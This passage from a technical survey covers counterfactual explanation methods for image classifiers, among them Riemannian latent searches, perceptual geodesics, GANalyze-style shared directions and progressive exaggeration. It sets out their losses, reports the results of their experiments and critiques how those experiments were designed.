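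They also explain why a latent step should favour visible changes. If v is the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels, the latent gradient is Jᵀv, as in xGEM. A step along it changes the image in proportion to JJᵀv. In the invented example, let v = (0.12, 0.16, 2), so the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the texture as to the mouth. The latent gradient is (1, 1), and the image changes in proportion to (3, 4, 0.5). The mouth changes ten times as much as the texture because the generator amplifies the first direction and damps the second.

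Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the search stays on the data manifold when the generator is a well-trained normalizing flow, which is invertible. Because flows need a lot of memory for large images, the researchers also offer versions with autoencoders and GANs, where the guarantee is only approximate. An autoencoder loses information unless training is perfect and its code has exactly as many dimensions as the data. The researchers also point out that even a perfectly trained GAN may have no unique code for a given photograph.

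*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) applies similar reasoning to diffusion and flow models. It argues that a distance term limits how far the search can improve its main objective, whereas a search over the model's starting noise can move freely and stay on the learned manifold. However, the learned manifold may contain unrealistic images, and dropping the distance term does not exclude adversarial images that lie on the manifold.

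### Riemannian gradient steps

Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, use the pullback metric to correct each gradient step. Riemannian geometry is the mathematics of spaces where the measure of length varies from place to place. Their method, RSGD, computes

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}, \qquad r = M(z)^{-1}\,\nabla_z\,\ell\big(f(g(z)), y'\big)$$

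Multiplying by the inverse of M reduces movement in directions that M weights heavily. Dividing by the length of r gives every step the same latent length, so the search does not stall when the gradient is small.

The metric has a second part that keeps the code near the training data. Their VAE decoder returns both an average image μ(z) and a spread σ(z), which is small near the training codes and grows with distance from them. The metric adds the effects of a step on both:

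$$M(z) = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

Where the spread rises quickly, the second term is large, so leaving the data becomes expensive but not impossible.

They demonstrated this on a wavy surface with a hole in the middle. Ordinary gradient steps in the VAE's latent space led away from the data, while RSGD's paths avoided the hole. A normalizing flow represented the hole poorly, and its paths crossed it. This limits the guarantee for flows, because a smooth invertible map cannot turn a space without a hole into one with a hole.

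The larger tests used tables of personal data, not images. On census records, with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the ordinary search flipped 99% of predictions within 50 steps, while RSGD flipped only 70%. After 100 steps, the ordinary search had flipped 99% and RSGD 96%. The average distance to the nearest real record was then 0.33 for the ordinary search and 0.06 for RSGD. Adding a distance term to the ordinary search reduced its average distance only to 0.13. On credit records, RSGD's average distance was only slightly smaller, at 0.021 against 0.026 for the ordinary search, and it flipped 92% of predictions against 100%.

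For images, the pixel part of the metric can have the unwanted effect of cancelling the generator's damping of texture. In the invented example, it changes the latent gradient from (1, 1) to (1/25, 1/0.25) = (0.04, 4). The image then changes in proportion to (0.12, 0.16, 2), which is the classifier's pixel gradient, so the texture again changes ten times as much as the mouth. The spread term can prevent this only if changing the texture also moves the code away from the training data.

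A variant, RSGD-C, builds G from the last hidden layer h of the classifier under study, with G = J_hᵀJ_h. Pegios and colleagues expect G to be small where the class stays constant and large near the decision boundary. Zaher and colleagues object that adversarial perturbations can easily change an ordinary classifier's features, so distances between them are unreliable. Both variants also need a well-calibrated decoder spread, and Pegios and colleagues acknowledge that existing calibration methods work only for low-dimensional data.

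### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

The method that Zaher and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics or PCG, measures image changes with a robust network. Such a network has trained on images altered to fool it, and its features tend to follow differences that people can see. They use a ResNet-50 trained in this way on ImageNet, separate from the classifier under study, and take features h_k from five depths. The cost matrix is

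$$G_R(x) = \sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\, J_{h_k}(x)^\top J_{h_k}(x)$$

where N_k is the number of values at depth k, so that large layers do not dominate.

PCG optimizes a whole path instead of a single code. The path runs through codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T, usually with T = 10. It starts at the code of the input, and its other end is initially the code of a real image from the target class. For a cat that should become a dog, this can be any photograph of a dog in the dataset. A straight line in latent space supplies the codes in between. The method then minimizes the energy of the path:

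$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{T}{N_k}\,\big\lVert h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\big\rVert^2$$

Because the step lengths are squared, one large jump adds more to the sum than several small ones covering the same distance. Two steps with feature lengths 1 and 3 contribute 1 + 9 = 10, while two steps of length 2 contribute 8. The path with the lowest energy, called a geodesic, is therefore short and evenly spaced in the robust features. Differentiating E through both networks accounts for the pullback metric automatically, so PCG doesn't have to invert M.

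In the first phase, both ends stay fixed for 200 steps while the codes between them move. This produces a gradual transition from the cat to that particular dog, which may differ in pose and colour. The second phase takes 300 steps and also lets the far end move, minimizing E + λℓ(f(g(z_T)), y′). The energy term pulls the far end toward the cat, while the classification loss keeps the classifier labelling it a dog. The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps.

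At the same intervals, the method shortens the path. Of the points that the classifier already assigns to the target class, it makes the one nearest the input the new endpoint and discards everything beyond it. It then inserts midpoints to restore the number of codes. As the path gets shorter, the endpoint keeps less of the dog's pose and takes on more of the cat's.

Changing the weight λ on a schedule kept 95% of endpoints in the target class, at an average LPIPS distance of 0.21 from the input. With λ fixed at 0.0001, only 37% stayed in the target class. With λ fixed at 4, 87% did, but their average distance was 0.51.

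The choice of target photograph affects the result only moderately. Zaher and colleagues ran each search with 15 different target photographs. When they turned cats into dogs, the resulting images were on average about a fifth as far apart as random pairs of real dog images.

How the metric prevents adversarial endpoints is less clear. Zaher and colleagues write that it assigns high energy to movement in directions suppressed by robust training, but their formula implies the opposite. If the robust features barely respond to a faint texture, J_{h_k} is close to zero in that direction, and introducing the texture adds almost no energy. An image with the cat's robust features and a texture that fools the classifier would therefore have low energy and low classification loss.

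The protection probably comes from starting the search at a real dog, where the classification loss is already small and has little effect, and then removing differences from the cat. The loss also acts directly only on the last code, so a point that re-anchoring picks from the middle of the path was not itself optimized to reduce that loss.

### The 2026 comparison

Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four earlier searches on animal faces from AFHQ, human faces from FFHQ and plant leaves from PlantVillage. The main experiments used StyleGAN2 generators and classifiers based on VGG-19, a standard image network. Every method used the same encoder and generator and took 500 steps. For the four baselines, they chose the best of four step sizes using separate images.

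They report the flip rate together with measures of where the images end up. The semantic margin is a counterfactual's average distance to the 16 nearest training images outside the target class minus its average distance to the 16 nearest inside it, measured with robust features. A positive value means the image lies closer to the target class. Robust FID compares the counterfactuals with real target-class images as ordinary FID does, but uses a robust network. Robust LPIPS measures how far each counterfactual is from its original image, also with a robust network.

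| Method, on AFHQ | Flip rate | Semantic margin | FID | Robust FID | Robust LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | −0.48 | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.67 |
| Search without a distance term | 92% | −0.14 | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.79 |
| RSGD | 96% | 0.03 | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.68 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 0.05 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.53 |
| PCG | 95% | 0.74 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.17 |

REVISE has the highest flip rate but the worst semantic margin and robust FID. The classifier assigns 98% of its images to the target class, yet on average they lie closer to animals outside that class than to those in it. A high flip rate therefore shows only that the search changed the classifier's prediction, so flip rate alone cannot distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial endpoints.

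Pixel distance is no better as a guide. On all three datasets, REVISE had the smallest Euclidean pixel distance of the five methods but the second-largest distance in robust features. On AFHQ, its pixel distance was 0.73 against 1.14 for PCG, while its robust-feature distance was 2.70 against 0.31. Its images had changed considerably in robust features, though not toward the target class, so they were not simply copies of the originals with invisible noise.

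The size of PCG's advantage is uncertain because its developers ran the comparison and the robust measures resemble what PCG optimizes. To limit this overlap, they computed the semantic margin and the robust-feature distance with another robust network, an Inception-V3 that PCG does not use. However, two networks trained to resist adversarial changes may still give results closer to each other's than to a person's judgment.

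PCG also starts from a real target-class image, while the other methods start from the input. The semantic margin and FID both improve when the result is closer to such images, so part of the gain may come from the starting point instead of PCG's metric. Starting REVISE from the same target images would help separate the two effects.

The RSGD results don't fully test the method by Pegios and colleagues either, because Zaher and colleagues wrote their own version for GANs without the spread term that keeps the search near the data. They say the original code was not public, although the 2024 paper links to it.

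The exact numbers are uncertain too. A separate test of network layers gives a semantic margin of 0.42 and a robust FID of 7.1 for what appears to be the same PCG configuration on AFHQ, instead of 0.74 and 9.1. PCG performs much better than the baselines with either pair of values.

Another experiment applied the same search, still without a distance term, to a robust classifier. Robust FID fell from 39.7 to 16.6, compared with 9.4 for PCG on a standard classifier. Much of the problem therefore comes from how easily the standard classifier is fooled. But someone who needs to explain that particular classifier can't solve the problem by replacing it.

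### Checking a finished path

Users should check the images between the two endpoints as carefully as the counterfactual itself. Zaher and colleagues measured an average LPIPS change of 0.07 between neighbouring images on PCG paths, but 0.51 on straight latent lines between the same endpoints. A path can therefore look reasonable at both ends and still pass through distorted images. It helps to plot the classifier's score beside the perceptual change at each step. If the score jumps where the picture barely changes, the user should examine those two images and add more latent codes between them.

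A user can check whether the search has moved away from the training data by encoding the training images and measuring the distance from each code on the search path to the nearest training code. The same distances for real images held out from training give a baseline. This check detects unusual codes but not adversarial endpoints that lie on the manifold. Detecting those requires comparing image content.

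To check whether an endpoint is adversarial, the user can find its nearest training images in the feature space of a network that wasn't used in the search. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of their counterfactuals belonged mainly to the target class, while those of adversarial images did not. A counterfactual that has only just crossed the boundary may have neighbours from both classes, so a mixed result is less worrying than finding no target-class neighbours.

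In another test, simple classifiers trained separately usually gave the counterfactuals their new label, but not the adversarial images. Disagreement between classifiers is a reason to re-examine a counterfactual, but it doesn't prove that the counterfactual failed, because the classifier under study may rely on a feature that the others ignore.

Adding a slight blur or a little noise to the counterfactual can show whether the flip depends on fine detail. The user should apply the same change to the reconstruction and compare how far the two scores move. The test tells the user little when the endpoint lies almost on the decision boundary. A classifier that rightly uses fine texture, such as the surface of a diseased leaf, may also fail the test.

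For the last check, people who have not seen the scores view the reconstruction and the endpoint in random order, say which looks more like the target class, and describe the difference. If they choose the endpoint only about half the time, the images don't show a visible change toward that class, whatever the flip rate.

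## Learning one direction for all images

GANalyze learns a single direction and applies it to all images, whereas a gradient search starts again for each one. Goetschalckx and colleagues chose memorability because a network can predict it but people find it hard to describe in visual terms. GANalyze shows the same dog or cheeseburger at several levels of memorability. Sorting photographs by their predicted score explains little about what makes them memorable, because the highest- and lowest-scoring ones show different subjects.

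### How GANalyze finds the direction

BigGAN generates an image g(z, c) from a code z and a class c, and the memorability network, MemNet, gives the image a score f. Goetschalckx and colleagues call MemNet the assessor. Both networks keep their weights, and training changes only the vector θ. In the edited code z + αθ, α is the intended change in the score, and training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\alpha}\Big[\big(f(g(z+\alpha\theta,\,c)) - f(g(z,\,c)) - \alpha\big)^2\Big]$$

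If an image scores 0.70 and α is 0.1, the edited image should score 0.80. If it scores 0.76, the squared error is 0.0016, and the gradient passes back through MemNet and BigGAN to θ. Negative values of α train the same vector to lower the score. The class stays the same, so the method cannot make a picture more memorable by replacing a tree with a person.

For training, the researchers drew 400,000 codes from a normal distribution cut off at −2 and 2, and paired each with a random class and a random α between −0.5 and 0.5. For testing, they took two codes for each of 750 classes and edited each code with α at −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which gave 7,500 images. The average MemNet score rose by about 0.07 for each intended increase of 0.1 (a slope of 0.68).

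The edited images suggested what MemNet responds to. As α grew, the main object became larger, rounder and more central, the background often became plainer, and the colours became brighter. To check these impressions, the researchers measured brightness and colour from the pixels and used a segmentation network to find the object's size, position and shape. These measurements also rose with α. Dogs' eyes seemed more expressive too, but the researchers did not try to measure this.

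### Testing the direction on people

MemNet might give higher scores to images that people do not remember better. Goetschalckx and colleagues therefore ran a memory game in which participants watched a series of 215 images, each shown for 0.6 seconds, and pressed a key whenever they recognized a repeat. Sixty of the images came from the test set and reappeared after 34 to 139 others. No participant saw two versions of the same image.

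People recognized more repeats with each increase in α. In a logistic regression the coefficient was 1.92, so an increase of 0.1 in α raised the log-odds of recognition by about 0.19. The paper mistakenly attributes this effect to an increase of 0.01, which would raise the log-odds by only 0.019. Between the lowest and highest α in the test, the odds rose by a factor of e^(1.92 × 0.4), or about 2.2. If people recognized half of the least memorable versions, they would recognize about 68% of the most memorable ones.

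Edited pictures might also be easier to remember because they look strange. To test this, the researchers showed other participants a generated image and a real one side by side for 1.6 seconds and asked which was generated. Performance did not vary detectably with α (coefficient −0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.18). Based on this interval, the odds of a correct answer would change by at most about 12% over the whole range of α, far less than the change in memory.

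The slope of 0.68 shows that moving along θ raises MemNet's score, and the memory game shows that what MemNet learned also holds for people. The images would show what raises MemNet's score even if the game had found no effect. But the game's result makes it unlikely that θ raises the score only through faint patterns, because such patterns should not affect human memory.

For a disease classifier, a similar test would be to ask radiologists whether the edited X-rays look more diseased. If they saw no difference, the direction might still correctly explain a classifier that relies on something irrelevant to the disease.

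Neither test identifies which visible change matters. When the researchers related each factor to recognition separately, object size had the largest coefficient, followed by brightness and centering. None of the factors predicted recognition as well as α. The factors also rise together along θ, so one may correlate with recognition only because it accompanies another.

The researchers investigated object size further by replacing MemNet with a measure of size and learning a new direction. Larger objects were easier to remember, with a coefficient of 0.11 over a range of α from −0.8 to 0.8. They chose this wider range so that the objects grew by about as much as before, judged by eye. The log-odds changed by about 0.18 in total, compared with 0.77 for the memorability direction. Size therefore seems to account for roughly a quarter of the effect, although the size direction may have changed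 other features too. To test a classifier in the same way, a user can learn a direction for a suspected feature and measure how much the classifier's score changes along it.

### What a single direction averages

The loss also explains how θ combines images that need different changes. Let u(z) be the gradient of the score with respect to the code. For a small α, the edit changes the score by about α(θ·u), so training approximately minimizes the average of (θ·u − 1)². The solution is

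$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[u\,u^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[u]$$

provided the matrix has an inverse.

Suppose a generator has one latent number for object size and another for brightness. In half the images only size affects the score, so u = (1, 0), and in the other half only brightness does, so u = (0, 1). The formula gives θ = (1, 1). The score rises by the intended amount in every image, but each object becomes both larger and brighter. A user looking at one of these images might conclude that both changes raised its score, though only one did.

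A shared direction can also miss an important feature. Suppose the first number now makes the colours warmer, which raises the score in half of the images and lowers it in the other half. Brightness has a weaker effect that is the same in every image. With u = (1, 0.5) in one half and (−1, 0.5) in the other, the solution is θ = (0, 2). This direction leaves the colours unchanged, even though they affect the score twice as strongly as brightness in every image.

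Differences between images can also lower the slope. If the code has one number and the gradient is 1.5 for half of the images and 0.5 for the other half, the best θ is 0.8. The score then rises by 1.2α in the first half and 0.4α in the second, an average of 0.8α. Under this approximation, the average slope cannot exceed 1. The slope of 0.68 may therefore partly reflect differences between images, but a curved relation between code and score could also lower it.

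### Letting the direction depend on the image

Kocasari, Bag and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties*, replaced the fixed vector with small neural networks that compute a direction from the code. The i-th edit is

$$F_i(z, \alpha) = z + \alpha\,N_i(z)$$

where Nᵢ has two layers. They trained several such edits together with GANalyze's loss, and added a penalty on the cosine similarity between the edited codes so that the edits would differ. One memorability edit might then change the background colour while another moves the object. Each path is still a straight line, but different images move along different lines.

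They also trained GANalyze in their own setting and compared how much the score rose per unit of α.

| Property | GANalyze, original paper | GANalyze, 2022 comparison | Directions computed from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorability | 0.68 | 0.522 | 0.901 |
| Emotional valence | 0.44 | 0.28 | 1.017 |
| Aesthetics | 0.72 | 0.268 | 0.615 |

The two GANalyze columns differ partly because the 2022 test used values of α up to 0.5 in either direction, instead of 0.2. If the score cannot exceed 1, an image that starts at 0.7 cannot rise by 0.5. Only the last two columns are directly comparable, and there the new method does better on all three properties. This fits the averaging argument, since a direction that depends on the image does not have to work for all images at once.

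The gains came with less realistic images. For memorability, the FID (lower is better) was 61.56, compared with 54.7 for GANalyze. Kocasari and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger changes in their images. The assessors' scores rose by an average of 0.08 with three or five directions but only 0.02 with ten. They did not test the edits on people, so part of the steeper slope could come from changes that affect the scoring network's output but not people's judgments.

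Their measurements also show that one direction may reveal little about a scoring network. Their method and GANalyze both raised the score for emotional valence, which is how positive a picture feels. Their method did so while making objects larger, squarer and more central, whereas GANalyze made the opposite changes. A user with only one of these directions could draw the wrong conclusion about whether the network gives large objects higher scores.

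A long straight move also eventually gives a code an unusual length, because codes drawn from a normal distribution with more than a hundred coordinates nearly all have a similar length. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) reports that images deteriorate along long straight paths, while its curved paths, including great circles that keep the code's length constant, end in meaningful images.

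A curved path can be worse than a straight one. *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019) found that nonlinear steps learned by a neural network increased the FID more than straight steps did. It also linked how much an image can change to how varied the training set is. If a classifier's score stops rising at large α, the cause may therefore be the generator's limits rather than the classifier's behaviour.

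### Global Counterfactual Directions

GANalyze edits only generated images. Global Counterfactual Directions, the diffusion-autoencoder method by Sobieski and Biecek, applies a shared direction to real photographs without using the classifier's gradients.

The search adds random vectors to the code of one source image and generates a picture from each altered code. For every picture it records the classifier's score and the LPIPS distance from the source. A small network, called the proxy, then learns to predict both numbers from the code. If p_f is the predicted score, p_s the predicted distance and λ the weight of the distance, the direction is

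$$d = \nabla_z\big[\,p_f(z) + \lambda\,p_s(z)\,\big]$$

evaluated at the source code. Moving against d should lower the score while limiting the visible change. For every other image, Sobieski and Biecek use the same direction but try 128 step lengths and keep the result with the lowest combined loss. The images therefore share a direction but not a step length.

This procedure doesn't ensure that the direction works for other images, so it has to be tested on them. Sobieski and Biecek ran the search separately from five source images with an age classifier and applied each direction to 128 faces. The flip rate averaged 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. However, the five directions changed the skin, eyes and chin in different ways, so directions with almost identical flip rates can give visibly different explanations.

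A single direction also changed different features in different faces. One age direction changed a woman's skin and mouth, but in two men it mainly changed the upper lip. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that the classifier associates moustaches with older men. A user who looked only at the woman's picture would have missed this association.

When one shared direction fails on many images, another may still work. The proxy's second derivatives give further directions, at right angles to one another, along which the slope of the predicted loss changes fastest. Most of these flipped fewer predictions than the gradient direction did. The exception was one direction for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, which flipped 99.2% of X-ray predictions, compared with 78.3% for the gradient direction.

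Sobieski and Biecek also tried the method with StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and with ALAE, an autoencoder that they group with VAEs. The table gives their results on CelebA-HQ. The last column is the share of counterfactuals that a face-verification network still matches to the original person.

| Generator and class | Flip rate | FID | Same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion autoencoder, smile | 97.5% | 7.26 | 99.0% |
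| StyleGAN-XL, smile | 92% | 16.4 | 79.2% |
| ALAE, smile | 98% | 14.9 | 72.1% |
| Diffusion autoencoder, age | 96.0% | 9.47 | 99.0% |
| StyleGAN-XL, age | 76% | 27.2 | 82.3% |
| ALAE, age | 71% | 21.3 | 79.2% |

Shared directions exist in all three latent spaces, but faces from StyleGAN-XL and ALAE lose their identity far more often than those from the diffusion autoencoder. Sobieski and Biecek attribute the difference mainly to weaker generation and reconstruction, so some of these faces may have changed before the edit began. They also used the settings chosen for the diffusion autoencoder with the other two models, which may have put those models at a disadvantage.

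The method reduces gradient calculations more than it reduces computing time. The diffusion autoencoder needs 250 network passes to generate an image, so trying 128 step lengths takes 32,000 passes for every image explained, whereas a GAN would need 128.

### When to share a direction

A shared direction suits questions about a classifier's general behaviour, such as which changes raise its score across a whole dataset. It also suits experiments with people, which need a graded series of images made in the same way. The feature should affect the score similarly throughout the dataset, as in a collection of aligned faces. If its effect differs between classes, learning one direction per class avoids some of the averaging.

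A separate search is usually better for explaining a decision about one image. A patient or doctor wants to know what would change the prediction for a particular X-ray, and a shared direction may add changes that matter only in other X-rays. A separate search can also find a smaller edit, because the edit only has to work on that image. To describe the classifier as a whole, a user can combine the results of separate searches, as *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* does with its attribute scores. Neither approach separates features that change together, which requires methods that isolate single attributes.

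The choice between learning a direction and searching separately for each image also depends on the number of images. Separate searches take less computation for a few dozen images, but learning a direction first saves most of the computation for tens of thousands. GANalyze trains on 400,000 examples, as many as the steps in 800 searches of 500 steps each. Each example takes somewhat more computation than a search step because GANalyze also has to score the unedited image.

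### Testing a direction on new images

A user should find the direction on one part of the data and test it on another. They should also use the first part to choose the sign, the range of α and, if there are several candidates, which direction to keep. If they chose the best of fifteen directions by flip rate on the test images, that flip rate would overstate how well the direction works. All images of the same person should go in the same part.

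The average slope can hide opposite effects because they cancel. If an edit raises the score by 0.10 in 80% of the images and lowers it by 0.10 in the rest, the average is an increase of 0.06. A plot of the change for each image, separated by class or by groups such as age, shows the opposite effects. For photographs, the change should be measured from the reconstruction's score, not the original photograph's.

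Random directions of the same length provide a baseline for the learned direction. Any large move may flip some predictions, especially for images near the decision boundary, and trying 128 step lengths gives each image many chances to flip. The random directions should therefore get the same search over step lengths. The flip rate should count each image once, however many steps the user tried, and include the images that never flipped. With 128 test images, a flip rate of 96% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so small differences between directions could easily be due to chance.

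Even a very high flip rate can come from a single adversarial weakness, since one direction may exploit the same flaw in every image. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) therefore adds a non-adversarial rate, which tests whether the flips depend on the explained model's particular weights. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) trains a second classifier to imitate the explained model from a different starting point, then uses it to filter out flips that do not transfer. If a shared direction θ has a much higher flip rate on the explained model than on the second classifier, this suggests that θ exploits a quirk of the explained model.

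A separate gradient search is worth running on the images that the shared direction does not flip. If the search flips them by making a visible change that the shared direction does not make, the classifier responds to another feature in those images, and the shared direction describes only part of its behaviour. If the search also fails, the test is inconclusive.

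## Training a conditional GAN on the classifier's output

Gradient searches and shared directions use an existing generator, whereas progressive exaggeration trains one to produce images that get the classifier score a user requests. Singla and colleagues designed the method for two-class classifiers and tested it on smiling and unsmiling faces, young and old faces, and chest X-rays with and without cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Training changes the encoder, generator and discriminator, but not the classifier.

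### One face at ten scores

With steps of 0.1, the user can request any of ten score bins, numbered here from 0 to 9. For an image x and a requested change δ in its score, the new image is

$$x_\delta = g\big(E(x),\, c\big), \qquad c = \text{the bin that contains } f(x) + \delta$$

Suppose a face scores 0.23 for "smiling", which puts it in bin 2. The encoder computes E(x) once, and the generator then produces one face for each of the ten bins. The table covers five of these bins.

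| Requested change δ | Requested score | Bin | Resulting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.03 | 0 | The least smiling version |
| 0 | 0.23 | 2 | The reconstruction |
| +0.2 | 0.43 | 4 | The last one before the decision boundary |
| +0.3 | 0.53 | 5 | The first counterfactual |
| +0.7 | 0.93 | 9 | The most exaggerated smile |

Only the bin number changes along this row, while the code E(x) stays fixed. The row therefore isn't a path through the space of codes, and the user can't measure the size of an edit by the distance between codes.

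The bin number enters the generator through conditional batch normalization, which gives each bin its own learned scale and shift for the feature maps in every block. The scale and shift act on features from E(x), so the same bin number can open one person's mouth and only lift the corners of another's.

The method produces no images between neighbouring bins. In the example, the prediction changes somewhere between the faces for bins 4 and 5, so the bin 5 face probably contains slightly more change than was necessary to flip the prediction. Narrower bins would locate this point more precisely, but each would contain fewer real images for the networks to learn from.

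### The four losses

The adversarial loss makes the images realistic and typical of the requested bin. Singla and colleagues use a discriminator that adds a general score for realism to a score for how well the image fits its bin:

$$D(x, c) = \psi\big(\phi(x)\big) + \sum_{i<c} v_i^\top \phi(x)$$

Here φ(x) is a vector of image features, ψ turns it into the realism score, and each learned vector vᵢ measures evidence that the image belongs above the i-th dividing line between bins. The ten bins have nine dividing lines, so the sum has two terms for bin 2 and all nine for bin 9. Neighbouring bins differ by a single term, which builds their order into the discriminator. If the bins were treated as unordered classes, bin 8 would be no closer to bin 9 than bin 0 is.

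Training uses the hinge form of the GAN objective:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1 - D(x, c_x))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1 + D(x_\delta, c))\big], \qquad L_g = -\mathbb{E}\big[D(x_\delta, c)\big]$$

The discriminator is trained to score real images above 1 when they are paired with their own bin c_x, and generated images below −1. The generator is trained to raise the discriminator's scores for its images. The bins come from the classifier's output, not from human labels, so a face that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.95 serves as a real example for bin 9.

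A KL loss compares the requested score p = f(x) + δ with the obtained score q = f(x_δ):

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If the requested score is 0.93 and the classifier gives the new face 0.23, the loss is 1.13. The loss falls to 0.07 at a score of 0.80 and to zero at 0.93. This is the only loss whose gradient passes through the classifier.

The last two losses keep the rest of the image in place. Both sum the absolute pixel differences from the original:

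$$L_{rec} = \big\lVert x - g(E(x),\, c_x)\big\rVert_1, \qquad L_{cyc} = \big\lVert x - g(E(x_\delta),\, c_x)\big\rVert_1$$

The reconstruction loss applies when the user requests no change. In the example, it compares the bin 2 face with the photograph. The cycle-consistency loss applies to edited images. The encoder encodes the bin 9 face, the generator changes it back to bin 2, and the loss compares the result with the photograph. If the edit changed the person's nose, the generator has to restore the original nose to keep the loss low. It can do this if it left a faint trace of the original nose in the edited image, which the encoder can detect but a person can't see. The cycle-consistency loss therefore discourages unrelated changes but doesn't rule them out.

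Singla and colleagues give the adversarial and KL losses a weight of 1, and the reconstruction and cycle losses a weight of 100 each.

### Removing one loss at a time

In an ablation study on young and old faces, they retrain the model with different weights. They measure realism by FID and identity by face verification, the share of generated faces that a recognition network matches to the original person. Latent closeness is the share of generated faces whose code is closer to the original's code than to any other generated face's code.

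| Losses in use | FID | Latent closeness | Face verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 53.4 | 81.6% | 72.2% |
| No adversarial loss | 67.2 | 96.1% | 99.8% |
| No KL loss | 44.9 | 77.2% | 99.4% |
| No reconstruction or cycle loss | 72.2 | 16.6% | 0.0% |

Without the adversarial loss, the images become less realistic, especially those with scores below 0.1, where the FID rises from 74.4 to 105.7. Almost every face keeps its identity, but this is probably a bad sign, because a generator trained without a discriminator can reach the requested score through slight changes that don't make anyone look older.

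Removing the KL loss improves both the FID and face verification, but nothing then directly trains the generator to match the score that the user requested. Neither measure tests for this match. A face that hardly changes will look realistic and keep its identity, but it won't explain anything about the classifier. Singla and colleagues check the match separately by plotting requested against obtained scores.

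Without the reconstruction and cycle losses, no generated face passes as the original person. Both losses share one weight in the study, so neither can be removed alone, and the result doesn't show how much each contributes.

The intermediate settings are harder to interpret. As the weight of the KL loss rises from 0 to 1, 10 and 100, face verification goes from 99.4% to 72.2%, 96.8% and 42.2%. The weight alone is unlikely to produce such an uneven sequence, so some of the variation may come from chance differences between training runs. The study gives only one result for each setting. The default weights don't give the best face verification, since lowering the reconstruction and cycle weight from 100 to 10 raised it to 88.8%, but this worsened the FID to 65.7.

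### Results against xGEM

For the main comparison, Singla and colleagues used faces from CelebA and chest X-rays from CheXpert, which contains 224,000 images from 65,000 patients. All images used were 128 by 128 pixels.

| Task | FID, xGEM | FID, progressive exaggeration | Face verification, xGEM | Face verification, progressive exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 106.3 | 35.8 | 0.0% | 85.3% |
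| Young or old | 117.9 | 53.4 | 0.0% | 72.2% |
| Cardiomegaly | 326.3 | 58.1 | n/a | n/a |

Much of this gap comes from the generator. The xGEM baseline used a VAE, which tends to blur images, and Singla and colleagues extended public code for 64-pixel images to 128 pixels without changing the default settings. A face-verification rate of exactly zero suggests that the VAE lost people's identities in the reconstruction, before any edit. Running the same test on unedited reconstructions would confirm this. The comparison shows that progressive exaggeration makes much better pictures than this version of xGEM, but not that conditioning on a score works better than searching with a gradient. A fair test of the two approaches would need to use a GAN for both.

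The two identity measures also give different results. For smiles, latent closeness was 88.2% for xGEM and 88.0% for progressive exaggeration, but no xGEM face passed verification. A blurred face can have almost the same latent code as the sharp original, so closeness between codes is poor evidence that a person would recognize the face.

Age edits preserved identity less well than smile edits. Singla and colleagues say this is because ageing affects the whole face, while a smile alters a small region.

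The classifier's scores for the generated images rose with the requested scores in all three tasks and covered the whole range from 0 to 1. The match was nearly perfect for age and looser for smiling and cardiomegaly. A user should therefore label each image with the classifier's score rather than the requested one, as Singla and colleagues do, and count a counterfactual as successful only if the classifier's score is on the other side of the decision boundary from the original image's.

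On X-rays, the generator preserved the shape and size of the lungs but reproduced the anatomy of the breast and the shape of the collar bones poorly. Latent closeness was only 27.9%, though this was higher than xGEM's 2.2%. If a classifier responds to such fine detail, losing that detail could be enough to change its score, and the row of images would not show that this was the cause.

Singla and colleagues checked the medical content of the generated X-rays by outlining the heart with a segmentation network. Average heart size rose with the requested cardiomegaly score. Heart size changed significantly when they edited healthy X-rays toward disease and diseased ones toward health, but the generated enlarged hearts still differed in average size from real ones (p < 0.01).

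In a test, online workers picked, by majority vote, the younger of two versions of a face in 83.5% of cases and the one smiling more in 77.5%. Guessing would give 50%. When they had to choose which of four features was changing, they were right in 77% of cases, from 99% for smiles to 50% for bangs.

### What conditioning buys and costs

After training, making a row of ten images takes one pass through the encoder and ten through the generator. Every input image gets the same ten requested scores, so rows are easy to compare, for example by measuring heart size at each score across a whole hospital's X-rays.

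The slow part is training a generator beforehand for each classifier, or for each attribute if a classifier predicts several. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), applied a modified version of the method to five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that look similar. They trained a separate generator for each pairing of a classifier with one of two collections of skin images, ten in all. Each took between a week and a month on one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, so the full set needed roughly ten weeks to ten months of GPU time.

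Zaher and colleagues measured 1.6 minutes per image for plain latent gradient descent. At that rate, one week is enough time to search for about 6,300 counterfactuals. This is only a rough guide, because their search ran on a much faster processor and larger images. Still, it suggests that training a generator is hard to justify for a few hundred images unless the gradient search fails or the user needs a graded series.

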